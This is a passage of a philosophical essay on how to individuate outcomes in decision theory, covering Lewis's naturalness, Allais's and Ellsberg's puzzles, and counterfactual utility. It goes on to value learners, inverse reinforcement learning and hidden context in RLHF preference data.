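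Williams considers two ways to avoid defining naturalness in terms of physics. The first is to treat "more natural than" as basic, with no definition. But an interpreter has to compare whole interpretations, each of which involves many properties. Suppose there are three cases to compare, and interpretation A uses a more natural property than B in two of them, B than C in two, and C than A in two. Ranking the interpretations by the number of cases then puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is circular in the same way as Maurice's preferences among holidays.

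The second is to measure length in English. Williams objects that if French speakers use "vert" for slightly bluer shades than "green", an interpreter using this measure would be inclined to misread them as talking about green. Someone who relied on English could make the same mistake about people in a mountain village whose idea of cowardice differs slightly from ours.

Naturalness can also depend on facts that nobody knows. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that "jade" applies to two different minerals, so being jade is probably less natural than being turquoise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to question whether naturalness determines which generalisations are rational. The rule for outcomes has a similar problem, because before the discovery a jade collector would have had a weaker claim to distinguish her stones than a turquoise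 collector, though neither could have known why.

### Is naturalness just reasonableness?

Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* makes the rule less dependent on physics by separating two kinds of naturalness. Metaphysically natural properties account for real resemblance and appear in the laws of nature. Epistemically natural properties are those we can reasonably generalise about from observed cases. Someone who has seen many green emeralds can expect the next one to be green, although colours aren't fundamental. Being an electron is fundamental, but people who didn't know this would have little reason to infer the mass of every electron from the masses of a few.

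Weatherson argues that naturalness matters to what people think and mean only because it matters to rationality. An interpreter shouldn't conclude that somebody believes all emeralds are grue, because that belief would need more evidence than the person has. Weatherson also allows that epistemic naturalness may depend on how humans generalise. Cowardice would fit this account, because friends who see a man back away from a diving board can reasonably expect him to avoid a climb. By contrast, an investor can learn very little about one share offered next to Volkswagen from what happened to another.

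But this argument is about beliefs, and evidence doesn't support desires in the same way. No observation makes it reasonable to want a long life in the way that seeing more green emeralds makes it reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green. If naturalness limits desires only because some desires are unreasonable, interpreters must already know which ones are. The rule then needs a theory of reasonable desire, as Broome's does, and loses its appeal for a moderate Humean.

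Lewis might reply that we need the presumption to attribute any definite desires. In his view, favouring natural properties is part of what makes an interpretation correct, not a discovery about human psychology, and nobody knows how to interpret people while treating all properties as equally eligible. This is a good argument for ranking properties somehow, but it doesn't show that the ranking must be Lewis's. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta raises a related question about knowledge. He imagines a rival measure, "graturalness", on which grue scores higher than green, and asks why truths about natural properties should be more worth knowing than truths about gratural ones.

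Philosophers also disagree about how much naturalness mattered to Lewis. Many attribute to him the view that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Schwarz argued in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006) that naturalness had only a limited role in Lewis's theory of meaning, which could do without it. In *Against magnetism* (2014), he found no evidence that Lewis held the popular view. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride replied with what they called decisive evidence, but Schwarz was not convinced, as he explained in *Lewis on magnetism*. Weatherson takes a middle position and treats the popular view as a useful rule of thumb. This dispute is mostly about the meaning of words, whereas the rule for outcomes relies on Lewis's remarks about desires, in which he explicitly gives natural properties a role.

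### People with odd desires

Some people do have odd desires. A hotel guest may refuse to stay on a floor labelled 13, but sleep happily on the thirteenth floor of a hotel that labels it 14. Her preference depends on the label, and a rule that allows a value learner to use only highly natural properties might make it impossible to describe what she wants.

Lewis doesn't treat naturalness as a strict limit. He discusses Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 when a number is large enough. A student's past sums may fit both, but Lewis thinks we should interpret the student as adding, because "addition can win by default". Somebody could still decide to quadd to tease philosophers, but they would have to say or think something that fits badly with an intention to add, and this evidence would outweigh the presumption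 in favor of addition.

The woman with the seat belt could provide similar evidence. If she counts the weeks of her life, drives carefully during odd-numbered weeks and takes risks once an even number is complete, her behaviour fits the strange desire better than a wish for a long life. Charity can also support an unusual interpretation, because a charitable interpreter considers the life a person has lived. Suppose Herb's mother worked at a Volkswagen factory that closed because of competition from Fiat. He might then feel disloyal if he bought a Fiat when he could have bought a Volkswagen, but not if he bought a Renault.

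The trade-off could work as a simple scoring system. Suppose an interpretation loses one point for every choice it treats as a mistake, two for every gerrymandered split and half a point for every fairly natural split. If Herb makes his three choices once, keeping "Fiat" whole loses one point and splitting it loses two, so the interpreter should conclude that he made a mistake. If he repeats all three choices twice more, keeping "Fiat" whole loses three points and splitting it still loses two, so the interpreter should accept that he cares about the distinction. If splitting "home" by cowardice loses half a point, the interpreter can accept Maurice's explanation after one round.

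This system also stops an interpreter from tagging everything. In the shop that offers 20 products two at a time, tags turn 20 outcomes into 380. That takes 360 extra splits, which carry a penalty of 720 points if they are all gerrymandered. There are only 190 pairs, so a customer who chooses once from each can't make enough mistakes to justify the tags.

Lewis gives no figures for these penalties, and the results depend on them. If the penalty for a gerrymandered split were four points instead of two, the interpreter would have to see Herb's cycle five times before accepting his distinction. A value learner can make a similar trade-off by favouring simpler reward functions, although simplicity alone doesn't separate people's aims from their mistakes. The score also doesn't depend on why the choices keep recurring. A broker who offered Herb the same three pairs of shares every week would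 soon supply enough choices to justify splitting "Fiat", even if Herb had never cared about the difference before they met.

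## Keeping outcomes coarse and modelling the context separately

An interpreter can count Herb's Fiat share as one outcome and record separately which other shares the broker mentioned, in what order and how often. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have built several models that treat context this way. These models also need limits, because a model that can explain any choice by its context is as uninformative as one that puts a tag on every outcome.

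### Outcomes that don't depend on the alternatives

Filipović would describe outcomes as things a person can choose, exchange and end up with, whatever the alternatives are. Maurice's fear of being a coward then becomes one of his reasons for ranking the holidays as he does, and a week at home counts as one outcome instead of two. Coarse descriptions can still include history. Filipović distinguishes $100 stolen from $100 received as a gift, because either could appear next to any alternative.

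One advantage is that preferences are again about things people can trade. This matters because Maurice's cycle exposes him to a money pump. He will pay a little to swap a mountaineering trip for Rome, then Rome for a week at home, and then home for the mountains again to avoid being a coward. Splitting "home" into two outcomes doesn't prevent any of these trades, since the travel agent sells the same holidays however Maurice describes them. Broome considers the last offer unfair because it turns an ordinary week at home into a cowardly one, as if the agent had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the agent uses no trick and knows nothing that Maurice doesn't.

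The drawback is that transitivity can no longer be a universal requirement. Filipović suggests instead that the rules of rationality depend on the kind of decision. He draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges a decision rule by how accurate, frugal and efficient it is in a particular environment. One such rule is to take the first acceptable option. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he takes whichever the agent mentions first and makes no further trades, so nobody can take his money through a series of trades. Filipović also cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, which found no evidence that anybody had exploited them in this way.

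This rule protects Maurice from repeated trades, but it also lets the agent choose Maurice's holiday by mentioning one option first, and an agent who earns a commission on Rome will start with Rome.

It's also unclear what the proposal implies about Herb. Filipović allows cyclic preferences when people rank options by two or more characteristics that matter in different pairings. Herb wants only a high return, so transitivity should still apply to him. But if his hatred of buying Fiat over Volkswagen counts as a second characteristic, his preferences may be as rational as Maurice's. Somebody still has to decide which of Herb's concerns count, but that decision now determines which rules apply to him rather than how many outcomes he faces.

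### Manners as a limit on what one may choose

Baccelli and Mongin propose a test they call theoretical expansion. They accept a redescription only if someone can develop it into a proper theory with the tools of decision theory. The theory's central idea should be applied everywhere it is relevant, and the theory should preferably imply the puzzling choices instead of merely allowing them. They apply the test to Sen's examples, Allais's choices and a puzzle about bets with unknown odds.

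A theory that Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura published in 2009 can be applied to Sen's cake eater. It keeps the description of each piece of cake unchanged and adds a norm function f, where f(S) is the set of options on menu S that a social norm forbids. The cake eater must choose from the remaining options, S − f(S). For example, the norm might forbid taking the largest piece, and she might then take the largest piece it allows.

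| Menu S | Forbidden, f(S) | Allowed, S − f(S) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium | Medium | Small | Small |
| Small, medium, large | Large | Small, medium | Medium |

The medium piece is the same outcome on both plates, but manners allow her to take it from only one of them.

The contraction property has to take the norm into account. Suppose every piece she can politely take from plate S is also one she can politely take from plate S′, and she chooses y from S′. Then she must also choose y from S, if she can politely take it there. In Sen's example, she can't politely take the medium piece from the smaller plate, so the property holds vacuously. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the theory preserves the property only trivially.

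That is true of Sen's two plates, but the property does restrict her choices from other plates. Suppose a plate holds a tiny piece as well as the small, medium and large ones, and she takes the medium piece. If somebody had eaten the tiny piece, manners would still allow the medium one, so the property requires her to take it. We can predict this from the norm without new information about her tastes.

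The theory loses this advantage if the norm can forbid any set of options, because f could then rule out every option the person didn't take and fit every choice, as the tagged score does. An interpreter therefore needs other evidence of the norm, such as other guests also leaving the largest piece.

Baccelli and Mongin reach a similar result for the woman who declines tea after her host offers cocaine. In Bossert's 2001 theory, an option is the set of outcomes it might lead to. At first, "tea" could mean tea in a house with cocaine or in a house without it, and she prefers this uncertain option to staying away. The host's offer rules out a house without cocaine, and she ranks tea in a house with cocaine below staying away. This explains her choices well, but the original uncertain option is missing from the second menu, so the contraction property again does not apply.

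### Regret and disappointment in Allais's choices

Baccelli and Mongin use a rule called minimax regret to test whether regret can explain Allais's choices of the certain p₁ over q₁ and of q₂ over p₂. An option's regret for each ball is how much more utility the other option would have given if that ball were drawn. The person chooses the option whose largest regret is smaller.

Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, winning 100 million has utility 1, and winning 500 million has utility 1.2. In the first choice, the largest regret for p₁ is 0.2, which occurs if one of balls 1 to 10 is drawn, and the largest regret for q₁ is 1, which occurs if ball 11 is drawn. The person chooses p₁, as Allais expected. The second choice differs only in what balls 12 to 100 pay, and they pay the same under both options, so the regrets don't change and the person chooses p₂. The rule satisfies the sure-thing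 principle but fails to predict the second choice Allais expected.

Disappointment, by contrast, comes from comparing a prize with what the same option would have paid on other balls. In a theory by David Bell, the person loses some utility whenever the prize is below the option's average payout. Winning nothing is therefore more disappointing with q₁, which pays 139 million on average, than with q₂, which pays 50 million on average.

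Baccelli and Mongin say that someone who looks only at the worst result of each option will then choose p₁ and q₂. This is a mistake about the second choice, because p₂ pays only 11 million on average and its worst result is therefore less disappointing than that of q₂. But their conclusion holds if the person weights results by probability. Suppose a shortfall of 139 million costs 2 units of utility, and shortfalls of 50 million or less cost almost nothing. Then

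value of q₁ = 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.99,

which is less than the value of 1 for p₁. In the second choice, q₂ is worth about 0.12 and p₂ about 0.11, so the person makes both of Allais's choices. But this violates the sure-thing principle, since what balls 12 to 100 would have paid now affects how bad it is to draw ball 11.

Accounting for regret preserves the axiom but doesn't produce Allais's choices, while accounting for disappointment produces the choices but violates the axiom. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's version of regret theory can reproduce the choices by assuming a separate draw for each lottery, but it also violates the axiom. Defending Allais's choices with these theories therefore requires giving up the axiom for sums of money.

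### Bets with unknown odds

The third puzzle comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. A person first chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black. The person then chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Ellsberg thought it reasonable to bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second, because these bets have known chances of one third and two thirds. But the second choice differs from the first only in that yellow now wins either way, so choosing these two bets violates the sure-thing principle.

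An interpreter could split "$100" into separate outcomes according to whether the person knew the odds. The theories that Baccelli and Mongin prefer keep "$100" as one outcome and describe the uncertainty in more detail. They separate uncertainty about how the unknown balls are coloured from uncertainty about which ball comes up. For each colouring, the theorist works out the chance of winning and applies a curved function to it, such as the square root, then averages the results over the colourings. In the table, every colouring and every ball is equally likely. The middle column counts twice because either unknown ball could be the black one.

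| Bet | Chance if both are black | Chance if one is black and one yellow | Chance if both are yellow | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.803 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

The square root favours bets whose chances don't depend on the colouring, so it implies both of Ellsberg's choices. Squaring the chances would imply the opposite choice in both cases. The theory is therefore much more restrictive than splitting Allais's zero by regret, which is compatible with any pair of choices.

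The sure-thing principle still applies non-trivially to each kind of uncertainty separately, but it fails for the two together. Baccelli and Mongin consider this a small departure from expected utility and the best result of the three. They conclude that theorists should be willing to revise the description of the whole decision, including the axiom they hoped to protect.

### Recording each choice with its frame

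In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed recording each choice as a menu together with an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may influence the choice but that the analyst regards as irrelevant to how good the options are. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

Suppose a canteen sometimes displays fruit first and sometimes displays cake first, and a customer makes these choices.

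| Menu | Fruit displayed first | Cake displayed first |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit, crackers | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake, crackers | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit, cake, crackers | Fruit | Cake |

She never takes crackers when she could have fruit or cake, so both rank above crackers. The method doesn't rank fruit against cake, because she sometimes takes each when the other is available. It doesn't count either choice as a mistake, but it doesn't determine which to serve.

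If the analyst has seen a choice from every menu, the ranking can't contain a cycle, but it can be intransitive. If Maurice's three holidays formed a cycle, each would rank below another, so he could never choose any of them from a menu of all three. Suppose he chooses Rome from that menu. Rome then ranks above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home, but Rome doesn't rank above home, because he stays at home when Rome is the only alternative.

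The analyst must still decide what counts as ancillary. If the canteen changes the display at random, the order of the food is probably irrelevant. But if the staff always put the freshest food first, the customer may have been choosing fresh cake over older fruit, and fresh fruit over older cake. The analyst should then treat these as different outcomes, and the customer's choices reveal a preference in both cases. Bernheim and Rangel's method therefore first needs a rule for deciding when two outcomes are different.

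The method is also sensitive to slips. If the customer takes crackers just once because she can't reach the fruit, the method no longer ranks fruit above crackers. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts discard such a choice when there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options, but analysts must then judge which evidence is good enough.

### Putting a value on what might have happened

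Other models give the context a value of its own. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) lets the value of an outcome depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either patient outright. No utility function over who gets the kidney can explain this, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which can't exceed both.

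Bradley and Stefánsson add counterfactual statements to Jeffrey's decision theory. Suppose there is one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, and a coin is tossed. In one possible outcome, the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails. In another, Bob gets it on heads and would also have got it on tails. If the first is worth 1 and the second 0, and the same holds with the patients reversed, tossing the coin to decide is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, while choosing a patient outright is worth 0. The same method applies to Allais's choices, since winning nothing can be worse if the safe option would certainly have paid.

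One could get the same numbers by labelling the first result "fair". Bradley and Stefánsson reject this because a label doesn't explain what makes the result fair. Their model identifies the relevant fact, and it treats regret and fairness as examples of one kind of dependence. But it doesn't specify which facts of this kind a person may care about. Herb could, for example, value a Fiat share less whenever he would otherwise have bought Volkswagen. His preferences would then be transitive, because Bradley and Stefánsson assume transitivity for preferences over these combined descriptions.

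Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study a narrower kind of context, such as a "best-seller" badge in an online shop. An option x is worth u(x) without a badge and u(x) + v(x) with one, where v(x) can't be negative. A badge on one option doesn't change the value of any other.

Under the model, removing a badge from an option the customer didn't choose can't change the choice. For example, if a customer picks the first television when only the second has a badge, they can't switch to a third when nothing has a badge. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that any choices meeting this condition fit the model, provided the data cover every way of putting badges on up to three options. With two options, there are four ways to place the badges and 16 possible patterns of choice. Only six of these fit the model, whereas all 16 would fit if each outcome were tagged with the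 arrangement of badges.

The model can also fail for a whole market. Suppose 70% of customers choose television a when nothing has a badge, 45% when only b or only c has one, and 10% when both do. The model can't produce these numbers, even though customers seem to be following the badges. Each badge alone draws away 25% of customers, so in the model the two together can draw away at most 50%, but here they draw away 60%.

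In choices between two shares, the model always gives transitive preferences as long as the badges stay the same. Suppose Fiat is worth 3 to Herb, Renault 2 and Volkswagen 1, and a "broker's choice" badge adds 3 to Volkswagen. If the badge appears only when Volkswagen is next to Fiat, Herb will choose Volkswagen over Fiat, Fiat over Renault and Renault over Volkswagen. An interpreter who knows about the badge can explain this cycle and predict that Herb will choose Volkswagen over Renault if Volkswagen has a badge in that pair too. If there was no badge, the model can't explain the cycle. Even if there was one, the model doesn't determine whether it gave Herb useful information or merely attracted him.

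### When counterfactual values keep preferences transitive

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, ask more generally what happens when utility depends on the results of options that a person rejected. They show that expected counterfactual utility satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including transitivity, if each object of preference includes the decision, its result and the results of the alternatives. It may not satisfy them all if the objects are only the lotteries a person can choose.

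In their example, each of three lotteries has three equally likely prizes:

- a pays 2, 4 or 9.
- b pays 1, 6 or 8.
- c pays 3, 5 or 7.

Each lottery pays 5 on average. Suppose the draws are independent and someone cares only about getting a higher prize than the rejected lottery would have paid. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 5/9, so the person's choices form a cycle.

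The cycle disappears when the alternatives are included. "a instead of b", "b instead of c" and "c instead of a" all score 5/9, and the three rejected options score 4/9. These scores resemble the tagged score, but they come from a fixed formula, so the formula also predicts what the person would choose from new lotteries.

Koch and colleagues also describe when pairwise choices are certain to be transitive for every set of lotteries and every way of linking their draws. Utility must then have the form

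u(prize received) + h(both prizes),

where h doesn't depend on which lottery the person chose. Since h adds the same amount to both options, it can't affect the choice between them. Regret that does affect such choices can therefore produce a cycle for some lotteries.

Another approach is to evaluate every option against a fixed catalogue that includes options not currently available. Each option then has one value, so preferences are always transitive. But an unavailable option can reverse a preference between the others. In one example, lottery a is worth the probability that a third lottery, c, pays nothing, and b is worth 0.5. The person prefers a to b if c pays nothing three quarters of the time, but prefers b if c pays nothing only a quarter of the time, even though c isn't on the menu. This approach can't represent Maurice's actual choices if he has the same catalogue of three holidays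 in mind throughout, because he would have to value home above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home.

A counterfactual utility can be transitive without being sensible. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone chooses between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. The more dangerous game earns a full point if the player survives and would have died in the safer one. The safer game earns half a point in the reverse case. If the results are independent, the dangerous game scores 5/42 and the safer one 3/42, so the theory recommends the dangerous game. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers may suit a judge who gives more weight to harm caused by imposing bail than to crimes that bail prevents. This defence is reasonable, but it requires a judgement about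 the setting that the axioms don't provide.

The size of the context's effect also needs checking. Koch and colleagues use a regret formula to explain a version of Allais's puzzle in which most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The utility of receiving y dollars when the other option would have paid z is

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)),

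where a higher λ means stronger regret. The formula fits both choices when λ is 0.003 and the draws are independent. But someone who wins nothing when the other lottery pays $4,000 then suffers as much regret as if they had lost more than $160,000. Lowering λ to 0.0024 still fits the choices and reduces this to just under $15,000, which is hard to believe too.

### Swapping the positions of two options

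An experimenter can measure a frame's effect more easily by changing the frame and leaving the options alone. Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this with 12 language models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Each model chose between investment portfolios labelled A and B, described only by expected return and risk, and had to answer with a single label. The researchers then presented each pair again with the labels swapped.

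A language model gives each possible label a score, and a larger gap between the scores makes the higher-scoring label more likely. Suppose a model's preference for portfolio X over Y is worth 0.5, and being labelled A is worth 1.5. When X is A, the score for A exceeds the score for B by 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. After the swap, the gap is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. The model favours A both times, so it seems to prefer X and then Y. Half the difference between the two gaps recovers the preference:

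(2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

The effect of the label is half their sum, 1.5. When a model's scores were hidden, Buchanan and Foster estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

They also paired each of 170 portfolios with itself. Their index runs from 0, for a model that always chooses the same label, to 1, for a model that ignores labels and so chooses A half the time. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, meaning a split more uneven than 95 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.836, a split of about 58 to 42. Most of the models with visible scores favoured the first option.

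Correcting for position made the choices much more orderly. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability. When two choices implied a third, the models made the implied choice in 85.7% to 100% of cases. An observer who saw each pair in only one order could have mistaken some effects of position for preferences, particularly when the portfolios were almost equally attractive.

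The correction didn't remove every effect of context. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two, which shouldn't change the odds between those two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. A score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 means they changed by about 17%. The experiment included older models such as GPT-4o and allowed no reasoning before the answer, so newer models that reason first may behave differently.

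The same test would separate Herb from the investor who always buys the last share the broker mentions. If the broker reverses the order, that investor switches shares, and averaging the two presentations leaves no preference between the shares. Herb chooses Volkswagen over Fiat in either order, so his cycle remains. The swap shows that position affects the investor's choices, but not that it should be irrelevant. If the broker always mentions his best tip last, the investor may have been following good advice, and averaging would discard that information.

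## How value learners decide what counts as an outcome

The engineers who build a value learner choose the inputs to its reward function, and so decide which differences between outcomes can affect the score. Suppose a broker lists shares for an investor. If the only input is the share's name, Fiat must get the same score wherever it appears on the list, but if position is also an input, Fiat can get a different score when it is mentioned last. Every value learner therefore contains a rule of individuation, which treats two outcomes as the same if the reward function receives the same inputs for both.

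### What the reward function can depend on

Most reinforcement learning systems score the current situation regardless of how it came about. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the standard reward functions, which may depend on a state, on a state and action, or on a state, action and next state. They leave out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because these are hard to learn. For example, a person who chooses between two options once a day has more than a billion possible histories after 30 days.

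Suppose Ines buys her lunch at either a café or a bakery. Each shop gives her a €1 voucher, which she can use only at the same shop on the next working day. For ten days she alternates between the two, starting with the café, so she never uses a voucher. She also walks to the café along the river, although the main road is five minutes quicker. A value learner starts with the information that she likes to save money and time, and has to infer her other preferences from her choices.

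| What the reward may depend on, besides money and time | Alternating between shops | Walking by the river |
|---|---|---|
| Where she eats (a single state) | At least five mistakes | A mistake every time |
| Where she eats and which way she walks (state and action) | At least five mistakes | Consistent |
| Everything she has done so far (the whole history) | Consistent | Consistent |
| Where she eats and whether she ate there the day before (hand-chosen features) | Consistent | A mistake every time |

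In the first two rows, the learner must give each shop the same score every day. If Ines prefers the café, her five bakery lunches are mistakes, and if she prefers the bakery, her five café lunches are. If she likes them equally, she has wasted nine vouchers. In the last row, the learner can explain the alternation by a liking for variety and predict that she will go to the café on day 11. In the third row, it can fit everything but can't predict her next choice, because the history up to day 11 is new and a utility over whole histories could give it any score.

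A reward over single states could also fit the alternation if each state included the vouchers in her pocket, just as it could fit the warehouse robot's choices once each state included the robot's log.

Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function of the standard kinds. One of their examples amounts to painting two rooms in different colours. Suppose that painting the first room red and the second blue earns the highest possible total, and so does the reverse. If the reward depends only on the room and the colour, the totals for painting both rooms red and both rooms blue must have the same sum as the totals for the two mixed schemes. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both must equal it. A learner using such a reward that watched a decorator paint some flats red and blue and others blue and red would conclude that the decorator didn't care about colour,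 and might paint the next flat entirely red.

Still, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any fixed way of choosing actions based only on the current state, some reward for states and actions makes it optimal. But these rewards usually can't express tasks that depend on what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the starting point. Maurice's fear of being a coward also depends on whether he could have gone mountaineering, so a learner can represent it only if its states include what the travel agent offered.

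A good argument for keeping the reward's inputs few is that the reward can then still work when the world changes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that can take action a to reach place A or action b to reach place B, and that keeps going to A. Either a reward for being in A or a reward for taking action a would explain this. If someone then rewires the world so that a leads to B, a learner with the second reward ends up in the wrong place. The paper proves that a learned reward keeps working after every change of this kind only if it depends on the state alone. This helps only if the person cares about states alone, because if Ines enjoys going by the river, a learner restricted to states will never take her that way.

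Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, try a compromise. They infer reward machines, which track a few facts about the past and let the reward depend on them. A machine with two settings, "ate at the café last" and "ate at the bakery last", would be enough for Ines.

### Grouping experiences by what the goal prefers

In all of these systems the designer chooses the distinctions. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose deriving them from the goal instead. They define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference relation between probability distributions over experiences. If the goal ranks neither A nor B above the other, they write A ~ B and put both in the same "telic state", from the Greek word for a purpose. The telic states for a goal g are thus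 the classes

S = Δ(H) / ~,

where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over experiences and ~ is indifference under g. For a gambler who cares only about the number of wins, every way of playing two slot machines that gives five wins on average belongs to one telic state, whichever machine pays out.

This is a mathematical form of individuation by actual preferences, the rule Lara Buchak drew from Dreier. It has the same weaknesses: it works only if indifference is transitive, which Amir and colleagues assume, and it lets Herb split "Fiat". A value learner also can't group a person's experiences this way until it knows the person's goal, which is what it was trying to learn.

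Amir and colleagues avoid the last problem by assuming what form the goal takes. They used data from rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into a left or right well for sugar water, where the wells differed in how much they gave or how soon. For each rat, the researchers counted how many more large than small amounts it received, how many more short than long delays it had, and how many more times it poked right than left. They scored the rat's experience as a weighted sum of these three differences, and chose the weights, with squares summing to 1, that gave its actual experience the highest score. The rats' weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than those of simulated rats that chose at random.

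The calculation treats whatever a rat did as what it wanted. The best weights are proportional to the averages in the data. If a rat's averages per trial are 0.2 for amount, 0.2 for delay and 0.1 for the right-hand side, its weights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. A rat that turned right out of habit would get the same weight on the right as a rat that liked the right-hand well. The learner needs a bias model to distinguish the two.

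### Temptation as a bias or as a finer outcome

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents one of the early value learners to infer preferences and biases together. It describes a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to the nearer branch.

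They explain this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Let k be 1, and suppose a donut is worth 6 as soon as Alice reaches the shop, while a café meal is worth 10 one step after she reaches the café. At the start, the donut is three steps away and the meal's benefit is five, so they're worth 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/6 ≈ 1.7, and she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the meal, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3. Alice is a naive planner, so she doesn't foresee this change. Beth has the same preferences but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

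One could also explain Alice's route without any bias, by splitting "donut" in two:

donut on impulse ≻ café meal ≻ donut planned in advance.

Both explanations fit Alice's behavior, but an assistant should lead her around the donut shop if she has a bias and past it if she values impulsive donuts. Evans and colleagues' model had no separate score for an impulsive donut, so it had to attribute her change of mind to a bias or to random error. Beth's detour is better evidence of a bias, since she appears to give up time to avoid an impulse. But she might have been walking to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed, which the model also allows for.

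In another test, the agent went to the donut shop twice and to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips to the café and asked them to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's. They rated explanations about temptation highest. This is evidence that people interpret one another as the model does, but it is evidence about Alice only if this way of interpreting people is reliable.

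### Ratings that depend on something nobody recorded

Chatbot developers often ask people to compare two answers to a prompt, then train a reward model to predict which answer people will pick. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model usually receives only the prompt and an answer, so it gives that answer the same score regardless of who rated it or what mood they were in.

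*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but isn't an input to the learner. It writes the rater's utility as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context. Because z can be a rater's income, the day of the week or a random lapse of judgement, the formula doesn't distinguish values from mistakes.

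They also prove that standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it wins comparisons, averaged over the alternatives. In their example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and most of its users are too rich to need information about grants. If 80% of users prefer another answer by 1 point and 20% prefer the grant answer by 10, the grant answer is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But it loses four out of five comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower.

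Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, examine where the hidden context comes from. They consider people who both write the prompts and rate the answers. For example, medical experts ask about obscure topics and like answers full of jargon, so a reward model may learn that obscure topics call for jargon, whoever is asking. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose giving the model the kind of user as an input. This requires data in which each kind of user sees each kind of answer, because if only experts rate technical answers, no statistical method can show what laypeople think of them.

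Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress also changes which answers raters reward. Datasets usually record the prompt, the answers and the choice, and often the time, but not the rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks. Suppose rested raters choose the more soothing of two answers 40% of the time and exhausted raters choose it 80% of the time. If half the ratings come from each group, the overall rate will approach 60% however many ratings developers collect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't yet tested whether this happens. Even if datasets recorded exhaustion, developers still wouldn't know whether exhausted raters want more soothing or judge answers badly.

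There is better evidence that the same rater gives different ratings on different occasions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a person who had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Of 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, they classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In a second dataset, 16.7% of pairs of prompts that differed only in wording received harmfulness ratings more than 30 points apart.

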